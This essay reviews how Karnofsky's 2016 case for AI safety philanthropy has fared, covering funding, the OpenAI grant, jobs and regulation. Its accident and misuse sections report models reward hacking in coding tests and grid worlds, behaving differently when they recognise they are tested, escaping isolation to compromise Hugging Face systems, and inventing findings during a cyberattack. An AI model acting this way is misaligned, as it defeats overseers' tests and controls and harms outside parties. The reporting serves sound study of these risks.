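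*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made it much easier to believe that useful work could begin in 2016. It was not independent support for Karnofsky, though, because three of its six authors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, had advised him on the forecast. It also could not show that a method for stopping a robot from breaking vases would still work on a system that understood the world better than its designers did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects of the risk that such frameworks neglect. The original paper had classified accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which leaves little room for management failures.

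Some early work did last. In 2017 Dewey highlighted a joint project by safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people rated a system's behaviour and the ratings guided its learning. This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard part of training chatbots. That counts against the old objection, although Open Philanthropy did not fund the project. Models trained this way often learn to exploit errors in the system that predicts people's ratings, a flaw that the 2016 paper would lead one to expect.

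### Accidents so far

Reward hacking is now common in leading AI models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models hard programming problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers. Nearly all of them tried to find the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui regards this as a shortcut learned in training environments where answers did leak, not as a sign of intelligence. If so, the models are repeating a behavior that used to earn reward, which is less alarming than a general desire for reward. But they kept trying where it no longer worked, so the habit had spread beyond the conditions that produced it.

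Reinforcement learning is probably part of the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared the model DeepSeek-V3 with a close relative that had undergone further reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for its relative, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which treats the result as suggestive because it comes from a single family of models.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models in small grid worlds designed in 2017 to study AI safety. In one, an agent is supposed to go round a track and receives reward for stepping on arrows along the way. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow over and over. Çağatan and Zhao had not told the models what the task was, so some of this may have been confusion. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score on the intended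 task rose from about −9 to 22. That closed more than half of the gap between it and the best model, which scored 48 without being told. Unclear instructions therefore seem to have mattered a lot for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, although Çağatan and Zhao play down their importance.

In another of their tests, on shutdown, one model scored very well for not resisting interruption. A tester who looked only at the score would have called the model safe, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect.

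Karnofsky's worry about systems that only look safe in testing has become more pressing for another reason. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and that in some experiments it behaved worse when researchers suppressed this recognition. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though what Anthropic observed is far from a system planning to deceive its makers.

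The most serious accident of this kind on record happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during internal tests of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident does not show how its public products behave. Still, the models pursued an assigned task in ways their operators had not intended, and they did damage outside the laboratory.

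OpenAI's response is some evidence against the fear that competing companies would never slow down. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

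These are substantial precautions, but OpenAI adopted the strictest of them only after its containment had failed twice. In between, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not sufficiently safeguard. The company still decides for itself when that point has come. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, but acknowledges that matching the aviation industry's rigor is still an aspiration.

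Karnofsky feared that a highly capable system nobody could restrain would use powerful technologies for a harmful purpose. No AI system has done anything close to that. People were able to stop the OpenAI models, and the harm those models did was to computer systems. Good evidence now supports the early steps of his argument, but the step from a contained failure to a global catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

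### Misuse so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported one of the clearest cases of misuse. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The models exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented them, which made the attackers less effective.

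Karnofsky had this kind of user in mind, but the damage was more familiar, since states were stealing secrets through computer networks long before they had AI to help them. In his worst cases, AI helped develop a new technology that gave its owner overwhelming power. The attack is better evidence that AI can replace scarce skilled labour, and so let a small group attempt more, than it is for those cases. OpenAI expects the same abilities to help defenders find and fix weaknesses, but warns that the defenders' advantage may be temporary.

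### Jobs so far

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers. Employers were mainly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were largest where AI does tasks in place of people.

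AI may not be the whole explanation. The pattern weakens when the researchers control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. It is also stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The researchers present the findings as early warning signs and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. The two results can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may find a different one and not be counted as unemployed. French data look similar to the payroll study's. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment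 did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

So far, this fits Karnofsky's expectation that the effects on jobs would come gradually. The American gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and anyone can now track it in published data. Governments therefore have some of the time he was counting on for them to respond, though they may not use it.

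## From a neglected field to a billion dollars a year

Karnofsky based his claim that the cause was "highly neglected" in part on its very small budgets. The two established institutes in GiveWell's 2015 survey, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had about $1 million a year. Musk's $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute was passing on to researchers, was about five times their combined annual budget. By May 2016 Musk had turned his attention, and much of his money, to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

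Karnofsky was also concerned that most of the specialist groups had ties to effective altruism and that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream AI research. Leading AI researchers had little reason to take up the subject because their field did not reward it. He acknowledged that the subject might not stay neglected. Several well-funded AI labs had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and if they ended up pursuing every useful line of work, the Project's grants would be unnecessary.

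### The first grants

Karnofsky planned to begin with "shovel-ready" grants to existing groups, which staff could assess quickly. He also wanted to pay for technical research on preventing accidents, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops and individual researchers. To reduce misuse, he hoped to support independent analysis of how governments and companies should respond in different scenarios. He also wanted fellowships and similar programmes to train people to understand both AI and its risks.

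Except for the ready-to-fund grants, all of this required the Project to first find suitable people and sometimes persuade them that the work was worth doing, so staff time was scarcer than money. Only Daniel Dewey worked on the cause full-time. Karnofsky's principles slowed the work further, since he wanted a lot of outside advice before any major grant and did not trust non-technical staff to choose among technical projects. The Project had contributed to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme only because a panel of experts chose which proposals to fund.

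Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported about $11 million in AI grants for the first year. Most of it went to four groups:

- $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley
- $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms
- about $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute
- $500,000 to MIRI

Nearly three-quarters of the money therefore went to two university groups, which suited Karnofsky's hope of drawing in mainstream researchers. But AI received less than biosecurity, criminal justice or farm animal welfare, although he had planned to give it the most senior staff time. He wrote that the staff could not yet point to any tangible impact, which is hardly surprising after a year. In farm animal welfare, however, grantees had already won pledges from America's 25 largest grocers, food-service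 companies and food manufacturers to stop using eggs from caged hens. There was no similar result to look for in AI, so a donor would have struggled to tell whether the first year had gone well.

In 2012, Karnofsky had advised donors to withhold money from MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff still had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and they worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended. Their write-up, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, explains why they nevertheless raised MIRI's funding to $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of its work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one would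 send a weaker signal. Its technical advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget because there was some chance that the research would prove extremely valuable.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 the funder recommended $30 million for OpenAI, nearly three times its total funding for AI in 2016. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

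OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and the funder had replied with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It thought its AI work would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, a leading AI laboratory would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Its technical advisers had largely persuaded it that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for research on the alignment problem and for serious study of future policy problems.

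Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not make the advice more independent. Open Philanthropy had relied on its advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and Amodei and Christiano worked at one of them.

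Some people thought a board seat for $30 million was a bargain, since that was only about 3% of the money OpenAI eventually expected to have. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else, most obviously the public approval of a major funder of AI safety. He worried that newcomers would later take the grant as a sign that the people who knew most about the risks approved of OpenAI.

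Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed the approval. One also pointed out that its backers had only pledged $1 billion, so OpenAI did not necessarily have the money. Hoffman answered that if $30 million was a large sum to OpenAI, the funder was helping to expand an organisation that he believed made AI more dangerous.

Both of his worries have some merit. OpenAI spent only around $30 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was a substantial addition. Open Philanthropy had itself worried about implying endorsement, which was part of why it kept MIRI's first grant small.

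As OpenAI became a leading AI company, critics increasingly argued that the grant had helped speed up AI, leaving less time to prepare for it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world. He said it had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He added that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. Other defenders argue that OpenAI already existed and had other backers, so without the grant it would probably have gone to investors sooner.

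The seat did not give the funder lasting influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He returned within days, and she left the board.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading laboratories, and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. OpenAI's importance is no longer in doubt, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for seeing it so early. It is much harder to establish whether Karnofsky's presence changed what OpenAI did, because most of the evidence would be in private conversations and board meetings.

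Nobody can know what would have happened without the grant. OpenAI might have grown more slowly, or it might have taken commercial money before 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. Another director might have cared less about safety. Even someone who knew all this would have to weigh a slightly faster race against a slightly more careful competitor, so it is too strong to call the grant either a proven disaster or a success. A fairer criticism is that Open Philanthropy's published reasoning did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI, even though Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that rapid progress could make every risk worse.

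### Training people

Karnofsky had also argued that money spent on people could pay off even if their first projects came to nothing. Coefficient Giving's favourite example is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. According to the funder, MATS began as a side project of students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and received a first grant of $250,000 from the funder in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

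These results are self-reported, and they do not show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. A programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants tends to select people who are already able and committed. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show the programme's effect. Berger, who wrote the letter describing these results, disclosed that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager. Still, the growth from five fellows to several hundred a year is the sort of slow return that Karnofsky said philanthropy was good at waiting for.

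### From $11 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its broader total also includes security and field-building. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), that total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

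The increase is partly an attempt to catch up. Berger (2025) admitted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that spending on technical safety in 2024 had been "too slow". The funder had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and its earlier technical grants had been disappointing. It had also been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real systems. The admission is awkward because the funder had put so much staff time into AI in 2016 to be ready for later opportunities. It had anticipated the technology earlier than almost any other philanthropist, but still lacked the people it needed when the research became more promising.

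Its grants have since become much larger, and it approves them much faster. In 2026 it approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky wanted slow consultation. Speed makes sense if transformative AI is a few years away, but it also gives people less chance to notice a problem like the one critics see in the OpenAI grant.

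Staff time is still the main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from 2026, estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million to grantees in the first year. If the job went unfilled, much of that money would usually sit unspent for another year. One commenter was puzzled, because he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some groups wanted money from other donors, some extra spending would fall below the funder's standard, and the staff had no time to keep reassessing every grantee. Creating new organisations took even longer, since a grantmaker had to find a gap and then recruit a founder.

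The shortage was different in 2016, when there was also little to fund. By 2025, Karnofsky could give 80,000 Hours a list of 39 projects he wanted people to take on. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) publicly calls for founders to start ambitious new projects.

### Is the field still neglected?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving was still arguing that the field was neglected. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to exceed that, so the gap with climate has probably narrowed a great deal.

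The sums still look tiny next to the AI industry's spending. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, put capital spending on AI data centres at more than $200 billion in 2024, more than a thousand times the funder's $168 million that year. But a data centre costs far more than a research team, and AI companies also pay for safety work, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much more money the field could use well.

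Other large funders are now arriving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, each seem likely to direct hundreds of millions of dollars to the field in 2026. More may come from Anthropic, which has gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Karnofsky's former advisers Amodei and Olah, say they will give away 80% of their equity. Nobody yet knows how much of that money will go to AI safety.

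Stan (2026) observed in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that this makes the supply of safety money depend on how the stock market values AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that existing donors such as Dustin Moskovitz were heavily exposed too. One person he consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. This is only partly reassuring, because share prices can also collapse while the technology keeps improving.

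The field is therefore no longer neglected in the way Karnofsky described in 2016, when hardly any large donors funded it, but parts of it still are. Some policy groups need donors whose politics match their own, and many grantees do not want to depend on Good Ventures for most of their income. Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This estimate is also meant to attract donors, but the reasons behind it are plausible.

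### Regulation, then and now

In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was even wary of funding people to study misuse, because they would have an incentive to draw attention to it and so make premature regulation more likely. But because he thought governments might act too early anyway, he was interested in funding credible public analysis of whether and when they should step in, even if the answer was "not for the foreseeable future".

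If-then commitments later offered one way to decide when. A company promises that if its AI reaches a specified dangerous capability, it will have specified safeguards in place before going further. Karnofsky made the case for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and Berger and Oehlsen count them among the work they find valuable. Such a commitment largely avoids his 2016 objection, because developers have to do little until their systems become dangerous. In 2025, when he worked at Anthropic, he told 80,000 Hours that AI companies could reduce risk by trying out policies that regulators might later make compulsory. The difficulty with voluntary commitments is that the company itself usually judges whether its system has reached the threshold.

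His fear that pushing too hard could turn people against the subject has held up well. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. Berger thought the bill's original version had mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents, and admitted he had not predicted how organised the opposition would become. The funder, though, thought the result was too little regulation. Berger and Oehlsen remained sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms but supported proposals such as California's SB 53, which became law in 2025 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

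The federal government moved abruptly in 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to top models. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. These moves seem more arbitrary than premature in Karnofsky's sense, since AI systems could by then do serious damage through hacking. Because restrictions depend on officials' discretion, companies have to guess what will trigger them, which an if-then rule would specify in advance.

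Outside audits are closer to what Karnofsky came to support. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.
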